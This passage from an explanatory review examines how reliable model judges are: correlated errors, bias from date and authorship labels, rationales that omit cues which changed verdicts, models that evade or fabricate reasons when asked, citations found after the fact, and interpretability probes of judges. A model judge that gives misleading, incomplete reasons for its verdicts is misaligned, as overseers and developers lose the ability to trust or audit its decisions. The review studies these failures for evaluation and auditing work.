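| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
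| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They were also much more accurate than the small models, and adding weaker but more independent judges did not help on these pairs. On 300 comparisons about safety, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71% compared with 68% for the three leading models.

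Strong judges' errors may overlap because these judges get only the hardest or mislabelled items wrong. Hossain and colleagues tried to correct for difficulty, and the correlation barely changed. However, they measured difficulty by how well the small models did, which would not identify items that mislead only strong models.

The overlap also matters when people compare two systems. If ten judges each assess 100 pairs, their 1,000 votes are not independent. For one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent made a difference look statistically significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

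### The charge that judges are neither valid nor reliable

Chehbouni and colleagues argued in August 2025 that people had adopted model judges faster than anyone had tested them. Researchers had studied the judges' reliability at length by repeating prompts and making small changes to them. The evidence that the judges were valid was mostly that their scores correlated with human ratings, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that those ratings always measure what they should.

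One example is SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. The original raters used a five-point scale and a definition of fluency based on grammar and well-written sentences. Of three later papers that tested model judges on these summaries, one used that definition, another used its own and the third gave none. The papers used scales of 3, 5, 10 or 100 points. Under these conditions, a judge's scores can correlate with the raters' scores even if the two measure different qualities.

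Later results weaken part of this criticism. JudgeBench avoids much of the problem with human ratings because its labels record which answer is correct. On this benchmark, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model changed only about 2% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. It would be hard to call these two judges invalid or unreliable on that task.

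The same data also support Chehbouni and colleagues' view that validity has to be assessed in context. Kappa on JudgeBench was as low as 0.271 for other judges, which would have been hard to predict from their results on MT-Bench, whose labels are people's preferences. All 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth there but 20th on JudgeBench, so a team that had chosen it for its agreement with human preferences would have had one of the weakest judges for JudgeBench's tasks. By the same reasoning, Claude's good result on maths and coding answers doesn't show that it can apply a shop's return policy.

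### Uneven evidence

The counts from Zhang and colleagues also show that inconsistency is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than consistency is that it is right. Before anyone checks for consistency, the odds that an answer is wrong are about 1 to 10.5. They rise to about 1 to 2 if the answer is inconsistent, a factor of 5.3, and fall to about 1 to 16 if it is consistent, a factor of 0.65.

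An unstable verdict is a good reason to have a person look at the item. A stable verdict adds only slightly to the confidence justified by the judge's general record, and may add nothing if the judge is blind. Agreement among different companies' models deserves more weight than one model's agreement with itself, but much less than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

None of these checks show how many of the shop's judge's stable verdicts are wrong. To estimate that, somebody has to look up the correct answers for a random sample of them. If 12 of 200 were wrong, the error rate among all the stable verdicts would probably be between 3.5% and 10%.

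## Whether the judge's written reasons explain its verdict

Most judges write a few sentences of reasons with their verdict. If a judge rejects the coat reply and writes that the policy allows 30 days, not 60, the shop can check that statement against the policy. But a model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, and it can easily write a good reason for rejecting the reply even if that reason didn't lead to the rejection.

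To test whether a judge's written reasons explain its verdict, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a label naming an answer's supposed author, and change nothing else. If the verdict changes, the cue helped cause it, and faithful reasons should mention the cue.

### Verdicts that follow a date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They added two statements under each pair, for example that response 1 was recent (2025) and response 2 was old (1950), then swapped the dates and ran the same pairs again.

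GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of the factual pairs when that answer was dated 2025, and in 42% when it was dated 1950. This 30-percentage-point difference is the verdict shift rate. Marioriyad and colleagues define the rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as a net change, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore changed. GPT-4o justified its choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none of its rationales mentioned the dates.

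A larger study by an overlapping group, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. For dates, five of the judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Mentioned | Shift, stories | Mentioned |
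|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

The sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates.

Dates affected GPT-4o and Qwen3 about equally on factual answers, but the effect was noticeable only in Qwen3's rationales. Even Qwen3 hardly mentioned the dates when it judged stories. A judge may mention a label when it sounds like a good reason for the verdict. "More current information" is a sensible reason to prefer a factual answer, but it's hard to explain why a story should be better for being new.

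A date can be relevant. A 1950 explanation of how the brain works may well be outdated, and a careful person might allow for that. This makes the charge of bias weaker, but the rationale can still be tested, because a judge with a good reason to distrust an explanation from 1950 should be able to write that reason down.

### What the acknowledgment rate counts

The rate covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so Qwen3's 57% isn't the share of changed verdicts for which it acknowledged the label. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason more faithfully, uses a narrower count. It takes questions that a model answers correctly, adds a hint towards a wrong answer, and looks for acknowledgments only where the model switched to the hinted answer. The same count for judges would show how often a judge acknowledges a label that changed its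 verdict.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it affected the verdict, either. When labels said that a black or white person had written the factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but its choices shifted by only three points. Gemma mentioned it in 25%, with no net shift. These rationales may be unfaithful because they name a factor that made no difference, or the judges may have mentioned the label only in passing.

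The acknowledgment rate should also be zero when the label has no effect. None of the six judges mentioned gender, and gender labels shifted their choices by at most six points, in no consistent direction. So the acknowledgment rate means little unless we also know the size of the shift. The troubling cases have a large shift and few acknowledgments, and they are more common with stories. Across all judges and labels, Marioriyad and colleagues found an average shift of about 18 points and an average acknowledgment rate of 10% on the factual answers, compared with 23 points and 2% on the stories.

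### Judges from 2026

All of these judges are old models. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two smaller models with a wide range of cues in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They sent each original prompt twice to find verdicts that changed even when the prompt did not, and subtracted these from their results.

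Some of the best-known biases had nearly disappeared in the newer judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21% and 37% for two older judges. Lukassen and colleagues treat 5% as the smallest effect that matters, and claims that most people preferred an answer, or that a famous model had written it, no longer had an effect clearly above that. But emotional tone and citations affected the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. Averaged over all twelve tests, the five newer judges reacted wrongly 8.6% to 11.3% of the time beyond chance, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o.

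The citations in this test were invented, and answers with citations tended to lose support. This may reflect good judgment rather than bias, since some of the citations were implausible.

Authorship labels also still affect judges' scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate sets of ingredients for a story. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited "another language model". The set's actual source changed the score by only 0.02 points. All ten judges favoured the sets labelled as their own, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising the scores of those sets, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of sets credited to others.

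Both sets of results concern verdicts and scores, so they don't show whether newer judges are more open about what influenced them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gives some reason to hope they are. It reports that eleven models tended to reason openly about a planted cue even when they could have followed it silently. But those models were solving problems at length, not justifying a verdict in two sentences. GPT-4o's 0% is therefore a poor guide to a current judge, and a team that relies on rationales should run the test itself, which takes 200 calls for 100 pairs and two label orders.

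### What a short rationale may leave out

One could argue that the omission of the date shows only that GPT-4o's rationale is incomplete, not that it is false. The prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and a date isn't a quality of the response. Similarly, a teacher justifying a B will write about the essay's argument and not mention that it was the last essay of a long evening. The teacher's comments may all be true, and they may have affected the grade too.

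The strength of the defence depends on what the judge writes when the labels are swapped. If it prefers answer 1 as clearer before the swap and answer 2 as clearer afterwards, one of the rationales is false, because the texts haven't changed. If it instead calls answer 1 clearer and then calls answer 2 more complete, both statements could be true, with the date deciding which quality counted for more. Comparing the two rationales for each pair would distinguish these cases, which an acknowledgment rate can't do.

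Asking the model directly is another way to rule out brevity as the reason for an omission. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted reasoning in a model's private thinking to make it leave an expected item out of a list, then asked why the item was missing. They sorted the replies into disclosures of the real cause, evasions that left it out, and fabrications that gave a false one. As the title indicates, models tended not to disclose the real cause.

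A rationale can be true and still mislead someone who acts on it. Suppose the shop's reply gets both the return window and the refund method wrong, but the judge mentions only the window. A developer corrects the window, and the judge rejects the reply again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied refusals that, like this one, had several reasons. Three model judges scored 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. But those scores hardly predicted whether acting on an explanation would get the request approved, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

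A short rationale can be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the verdict is defensible, but not for an auditor who wants to predict the next verdict. For example, an auditor who read all of GPT-4o's rationales would not learn that changing a date could change the winner.

### Evidence on both sides, a verdict for one

Brevity doesn't excuse a judge that writes down the relevant evidence and then rules against it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that decide whether the evidence on a claim supports it, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. In the main test, 150 claims had the gold label "conflicting", including the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges ruled that the claim was refuted, with an average confidence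 of 0.96.

Xu also tested four newer judges one at a time. The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples and told judges not to reduce a conflict to one side. In a second run, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list together with the original evidence and gave a verdict:

| Judge | One-sided rulings, no list | One-sided rulings, with list | Own list included opposing evidence |
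|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 of 150 (29.3%) | 27 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 of 150 (30.0%) | 33 | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 of 150 (48.0%) | 58 | 27 of 58 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 of 150 (21.3%) | 37 | 13 of 37 (35%) |

When Xu replaced the detailed instructions with a bare description of the four labels, the one-sided rulings without a list rose to between 59% and 64%.

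These cases are stronger evidence than an omission that the written reasons don't fully explain the verdict. When GPT-4o leaves out a date, its rationale is still consistent with its choice, and the qualities it names could still have contributed to the verdict. When GPT-5.6 Terra lists evidence on both sides and then rules for one, we can tell without knowing the hidden cause that the list can't be the full explanation, since anyone who followed it and the prompt's instructions would have answered "conflicting".

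In a separate query that didn't mention verdicts, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised two-sided evidence in 29 of the 44 cases where it had ruled for one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Each time, they quoted a passage from each side. Where the evidence really was one-sided and they had ruled correctly, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance, so their answers to this query aren't reliable. The query shows that the two judges that passed can recognise the conflict when asked, but it doesn't show that they did so while reaching their verdicts.

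The main weakness is the gold labels. Xu had two reviewers relabel 20 claims, and they agreed on only 10. One reviewer labeled three claims as conflicting, and the other labeled two others. An item on the opposing list may also be too minor to count as conflict, so a one-sided ruling would be right. Some of the apparent overrides are probably reasonable judgments, and the percentages are best read as disagreements with the dataset.

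### Different reasons for the same verdict

A cue can also change a judge's rationale without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for this with five small judges, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, that compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. The judges worked under five conditions: no labels, "true" labels, swapped labels, a placebo badge that looked credible but carried no information, and swapped labels that the researchers then corrected. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, so the "true" labels were inaccurate too.

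For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the explanation moved. They turned each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x,y)}{2}$$

where *x* is the explanation with labels, *y* is the explanation without them, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Two explanations that point the same way score 0. Two unrelated ones, at right angles, score 0.5.

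The reported average was 0.75 to 0.81, which looks wrong. It would mean a cosine of −0.5 or lower, putting two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries further apart than two unrelated texts. In other tests, where the researchers made one summary wordier or more confident, the same measure was 0.08 to 0.28, a much more plausible range. The higher figures may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. The explanations probably changed, but we can't tell by how much.

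A change in the explanation after labels are added to the prompt is weak evidence that the model invented its reasons. A verdict can have several true reasons, and a model's wording varies with every change to the prompt. A useful comparison would be to reword the prompt without adding labels and measure how much the explanations change.

Without labels, Gemma 2 chose summary 1 in 540 of the 1,000 pairs. It chose summary 1 every time with the "true" labels and 800 times with the swapped ones. Two other judges chose it every time in both conditions. A judge that followed the labels would have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but these results don't show that the judges followed them.

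### Writing down the evidence first

Marioriyad and colleagues prompted the judge to give its chosen answer first and its reason second, so the reason can't have helped produce the choice. The same is true of the keywords in the study of news outlets. An obvious remedy is to ask for the reason first.

When a judge writes its reasons first, its verdict does depend on them in one sense. Xu found that after gpt-oss-120b had written its reasoning, it gave its chosen verdict word a probability above 99.99% in all 279 responses, so the preceding text had already determined the verdict. This doesn't show what determined that text. According to the evidence review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

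Tapwal and colleagues propose a stricter version, Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting a passage for each, without giving a verdict. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the totals decide the winner. With this method, the labels had much less effect on the verdicts than when the judges chose a winner directly. After the researchers corrected swapped labels, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under direct judging.

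Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tried something similar and got a worse judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had a clear preference. In the evidence-lock version, the model recorded the strengths and errors of both answers in one call, then picked the winner in a second call from that record alone. Agreement with people was 71.7% for Claude and 70.0% for GPT-5. When the model recorded the same kind of evidence and gave its verdict in a single call, with the answers still in view, agreement was 76.0% and 75.6%. The evidence lock also made the verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Swapping them changed about 19% of Claude's verdicts, compared with 9% in the single-call version, and 16% of GPT-5's, compared with 8%.

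The two methods sound alike, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Proof-Before-Preference | Evidence lock |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts at the time of the verdict | Still in the published prompt | Removed |
| Pairs | Mostly near-equal summaries | Answers with a clear human preference |
| Judges | Five small models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| Main measure | Effect of labels | Agreement with people |

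So the results don't really conflict. In Proof-Before-Preference's published prompt, the "lock" is only an instruction to use the notes, because the prompt still contains the document and the labelled summaries. That makes it closer to Singh's single-call version, which did no harm but had no clear benefit over ordinary judging.

A method could also resist labels and still be less accurate. With Proof-Before-Preference, the small judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, with or without labels. This was mostly right, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that always answered "tie" would have resisted the labels perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find the better summary when there is one. Singh's pairs test that, but without misleading labels. Running both methods on pairs with a known winner and a misleading label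 would be a fairer comparison.

One advantage of Singh's version for an auditor is that the final call sees only the record, so the verdict can't depend on any detail of the answers that the record leaves out. But a false date could still influence the verdict by affecting what the first call writes down, and the second call couldn't correct it. The record also loses information. By a model's count, Claude's explanations included the criterion that had decided the matter for people 73% of the time in ordinary judging and 65% with the lock. Singh notes that the method changes several things at once, including the number of calls, so the missing answers are a likely but unproven cause of the lower agreement.

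In Xu's second run, which kept the evidence in view, listing the evidence first reduced one-sided rulings for three of the four judges. For gpt-oss-120b this was a clear improvement, but GPT-5.6 Terra's false reports of conflict on one-sided evidence also rose from 9% to 20%. Asking for a list of evidence seems worth trying, as long as the judge can still read the original. When a label shouldn't matter, leaving it out of the prompt is simpler.

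### Citations that support a verdict and citations that produced it

Anyone can look up a passage that a judge quotes, but the passage, like the policy it comes from, can support the verdict without having helped produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the statement depended causally on that document.

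The paper's example is a model that names the capital of Germany and has two documents to cite, one stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising its nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document, citing it is correct and faithful. If the model already had the answer and then searched for a document that matched it, the same citation is correct but not faithful. If it picked the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. A reader who sees only that the model cited the first document can't tell whether the answer came from it.

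Similarly, a judge that has memorized the chain's 30-day rule could reject the coat reply first and then find the line to quote.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate how common this is for models that answer questions using retrieved passages. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful than the model they came from, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense, because the reward depends on the answer, and a model can answer correctly without using the passage it cites. A model is likely to remember Wikipedia facts, so the rate could be quite different for questions about a shop's private policy.

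A tester has to alter the cited text to find out whether a citation is faithful. Deleting the cited sentences, as Deng and colleagues did, can leave other sentences that support the same verdict. A safer test is to change the number in the cited line, and anywhere else the policy repeats it, and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

An unfaithful citation can still help a shop check today's verdict, because the shop can see "30 days" in the quoted line, however the judge reached its answer. But the quotation doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts would reflect a change in the shop's policy next month.

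## Evidence from inside the model

Editing a shop's policy can show that a verdict depends on it, but not how the model uses the policy to reach the verdict. If a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes text), researchers can also alter the model's computation while it runs.

### Copying activations between two runs

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. The numbers these components output are called activations.

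Activation patching starts with two prompts that should lead to different verdicts. Suppose both contain the coat reply that offers 60 days, but the policy allows 60 days in one prompt and 30 in the other. The judge approves the reply in the first prompt and rejects it in the second. The researcher saves the activations from the first run, then repeats the second run, replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the judge now approves the reply, that component carried enough information to change the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, either the component doesn't matter or another one serves the same function.

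For a judge that gives ratings, the effect can be partial. Let *E* be the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{patched}} - E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}} - E_{\text{low}}}$$

If the two original runs have expected ratings of 4.5 and 1.5, and patching raises the lower one to 3.9, the patch has recovered 80% of the difference.

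### One assessment, two answer formats

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to study why a judge can seem to contradict itself when the answer format changes. In the paper's example, Gemma 3 12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered no when asked whether they were similar.

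The researchers studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The five tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence is consistent with another, how similar two sentences are, how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot's response is. Each item had one prompt for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a label, usually yes or no. The researchers then paired items that deserved high ratings with items of the same length that deserved low ones.

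Patching every connection separately would take too long, since the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B alone involves about 1.46 million connections. The researchers instead estimated each connection's effect from the gradient, which measures how strongly the rating responds to a small change, and the difference in activations between the two runs. They checked the estimates by patching the highest-ranked connections. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while random connections recovered almost none. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on reviews and responses, and Llama on reviews and consistency. For chatbot responses in Gemma 3 27B, five connections were enough.

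Next, they traced the connections that mattered for the yes-or-no prompts. They call the connections common to both formats the Latent Evaluator, and those specific to one format the Task Formatters. In their account, the Latent Evaluator assesses the item, and the Task Formatters then turn that assessment into a rating or a label. The grammar task in Gemma 3 12B doesn't quite fit this order, because the three shared attention heads are in the last few layers and most of the format-specific ones come earlier.

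### Disabling the shared part

If the shared part is specialised for judging, disabling it should ruin the ratings but spare other abilities. Feldhus and colleagues set the outputs of all its components to zero and tested what the models still knew. For comparison, they disabled equally large random sets of components. This is how accurately the models answered questions about clinical knowledge:

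| Model | Intact | Shared part disabled | Random parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In a separate experiment, they disabled the shared connections one after another, and the ratings eventually collapsed. They conclude that the shared part is a specialised system in every model except Gemma 3 12B, where it is entangled with factual knowledge.

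The evidence for this is clearest in the two smallest models. In Gemma 3 27B, disabling random parts did no harm either, and in Qwen2.5 14B the three random trials varied so widely that their average means little. The random comparison also covers only the knowledge tests, so it can't show whether judgment depends more on these parts than on others, as it should if they form a specialised judging system. Damage severe enough to cut clinical accuracy to 20% would probably ruin the ratings too.

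### Moving an assessment from one format to the other

The most direct test of the theory transfers an assessment between formats. Feldhus and colleagues saved the shared part's activations while a model rated a good item, then copied them into a run where it was answering the yes-or-no question about a bad one. If the shared part carries the assessment, the answer should change to yes. The table gives the percentage of answers that did, with an asterisk where there were 26 pairs or fewer:

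| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Similarity | Reviews | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25* | 4 | – | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

This evidence is strong for Qwen2.5 7B, because the activations came from a run that would have produced a number, yet they made the model answer "yes". But only two of the 19 results for the other models are above 90%, and 11 are below 10%.

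Feldhus and colleagues think the failures occur because the formatting parts can't use the transferred pattern, especially when three labels compete, as in the consistency task. This may be right, but the failures would fit equally well if the formatting parts did the judging themselves. In that case, as they also explain, the transfer should have no effect. They acknowledge a third possibility, that the shared part's activations may themselves be specific to the format.

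Another of their experiments supports the third possibility. They computed the average difference in activations between good and bad items, which gives a direction that can be added to the activations in a later run to raise the rating. A direction from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5 7B's average consistency rating from 2.75 to 4.94. But when they added a direction from the yes-or-no version of the similarity task to the rating version, the average rose by at most 0.43 points in any model and fell by more than half a point in two. The researchers again attribute this to the formatting parts, but a signal that was the same in both formats should have carried over more easily.

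### What this means for stability tests

Even so, the theory identifies a real problem with comparing verdicts across formats. A rating of 3 and a "no" are compatible if the judge says yes only at about 3.5 or above. In the lake example, the two sentences deserved a high similarity rating, so both answers understate the similarity. The judge seems to have made one low estimate and reported it in two formats.

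Suppose a judge rates 100 support replies, giving 40 of them a 4 or 5, 20 a 3, and 40 a 1 or 2. When asked for a yes or no instead, it approves only the 40 it rated 4 or 5. If a tester counts every rating of 3 or more as approval, the two formats disagree on 20% of the replies. If the cut-off is 4, they agree on all of them. A test of stability across formats should therefore check whether a single cut-off, chosen on separate items, makes the ratings match the yes-or-no answers. Only the disagreements that remain suggest that the assessment itself changed.

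This defence applies to changes of format, not to a judge whose verdicts change when the wording varies but the labels and their meanings stay the same. It's also of little use to a shop that uses the yes-or-no version, because a good internal score doesn't help a customer if the judge reports the wrong label.

Reading the score from inside the model might avoid the problem, but the gains so far are modest. For chatbot responses, Feldhus and colleagues' internal score correlated better with human labels than the written rating did in four of five models, but by at most 0.02, and it correlated worse in the fifth. The largest gain was on sentence similarity, where Llama's correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.82. The expected rating, which requires only the probabilities of the five possible ratings, beat the written rating in 14 of 15 comparisons.

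### What the internal score responds to

A stable internal score could still measure fluency. The two items in each of Feldhus and colleagues' pairs have the same length but may differ in almost every other way. A five-star review and a one-star review use different words and a different tone, and patching picks up whichever of these differences changes the rating. The coat prompts would be more informative because only the number in the policy differs. A grammatical sentence can contradict the one before it, so if adding the grammar direction also raises ratings for consistency, that direction may carry a general tendency towards high ratings rather than an assessment of either quality.

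*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that irrelevant cues can change a judge's internal state. Adding notes like "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" to answers, without changing their content, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. For several cues, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated the affected answers from the originals. Adding this direction while the judge scored a clean answer lowered the score, and subtracting it while the judge scored an affected answer brought the score back up. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

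A direction for one cue also worked for other cues, with about half the effect or slightly less, so it probably includes a general push towards lower scores. But the experiment shows that a bias can enter before the judge writes anything, and reading an internal score wouldn't necessarily remove it.

A model's internal signal of truth may also depend partly on how ordinary a statement looks. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of ten models. For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were almost perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The researchers then added typos, translated the statements, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda. The classifiers did worse on text to which the model assigned lower probability, even after being retrained on the altered statements.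 Heavy typos, however, may have destroyed some of the meaning.

How familiar an answer is to a judge also seems to explain part of the judge's preference, but far from all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why judges favour answers from their own model family, and its estimate of that preference fell by 61% after allowing for how predictable each answer was to the judge. The paper acknowledges that predictable answers may also simply be better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between how surprising an answer was and how much the judge liked it. Judges still preferred English when the answers were equally surprising.

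### Better answers in the hidden states

A judge's activations may also contain useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open judges on LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the human label from a judge's activations, was right 84.6% of the time.

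Much of this could be due to length, because a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on about 80% of these pairs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contained relevant information beyond those features. But on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the probe scored about 54%, no better than the verdicts. It also had no advantage when judges rated single answers against a rubric.

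The researchers distinguish three claims: that information can be read from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two but not the third. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly warns against treating information that can be read from a model as evidence of what controls the model. If the shop's policy is in the prompt, a probe could probably find "30 days" in the judge's activations even if the judge ignored the policy.

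Mukherjee and Sitaram's interventions on 41 of the judges give causal evidence about bias. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. They could also remove the judges' bias towards long answers, but this didn't make the verdicts agree with people any more often, so removing a bias doesn't necessarily give a judge better grounds for its verdicts.

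Probes depend on their labels, too. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains them on small models to predict a larger judge's scores, which might reduce the compute needed for evaluation but would also reproduce the larger judge's guesses. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains probes to predict whether a judge's verdict is correct. This could help identify which verdicts a person should check, but somebody first has to supply correct verdicts for training.

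### Prompted judgments and probabilities

A simpler method uses the probabilities a model gives to sentences instead of its written verdicts. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence without asking the model anything.

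*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared reading a model's word probabilities with asking it directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", but it may not give that answer when asked which word comes next. In six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, the probabilities usually did at least as well as the prompted answers. The two also agreed less as the question became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Similarly, a wrong label doesn't prove that a judge's underlying assessment was wrong.

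Those models are very old, and larger ones fit the pattern less well. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 newer open models with up to 35 billion parameters on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits as an answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Comparing the sentences' probabilities did better than chance in every model and beat prompting in the small ones. But when Gemma 4 31B was shown both sentences and asked to choose, it was right up to 95.3% of the time, much more often than when its probabilities were compared. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time gave the weakest results.

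Pasternak suggests that the models rarely write words in capitals or bold unprompted, so their probabilities for sentences containing them are less informative. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of punctuation. Using probabilities and choosing between two sentences both became less accurate, but the drop was larger for probabilities. The number of cases in which choosing was clearly more accurate rose from five to twelve.

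This is some evidence that a prompted judge does more than report which text is more familiar. The probability of a sentence is a measure of its familiarity, and the best models' choices were much more accurate than their probabilities. Pasternak also ran the test without the context, which amounts to using a blind judge. The larger models still did slightly better than chance, because some emphasis sounds more natural whatever the question, but they did far better with the context. At least on this narrow task, their choices depended on the evidence in the prompt.
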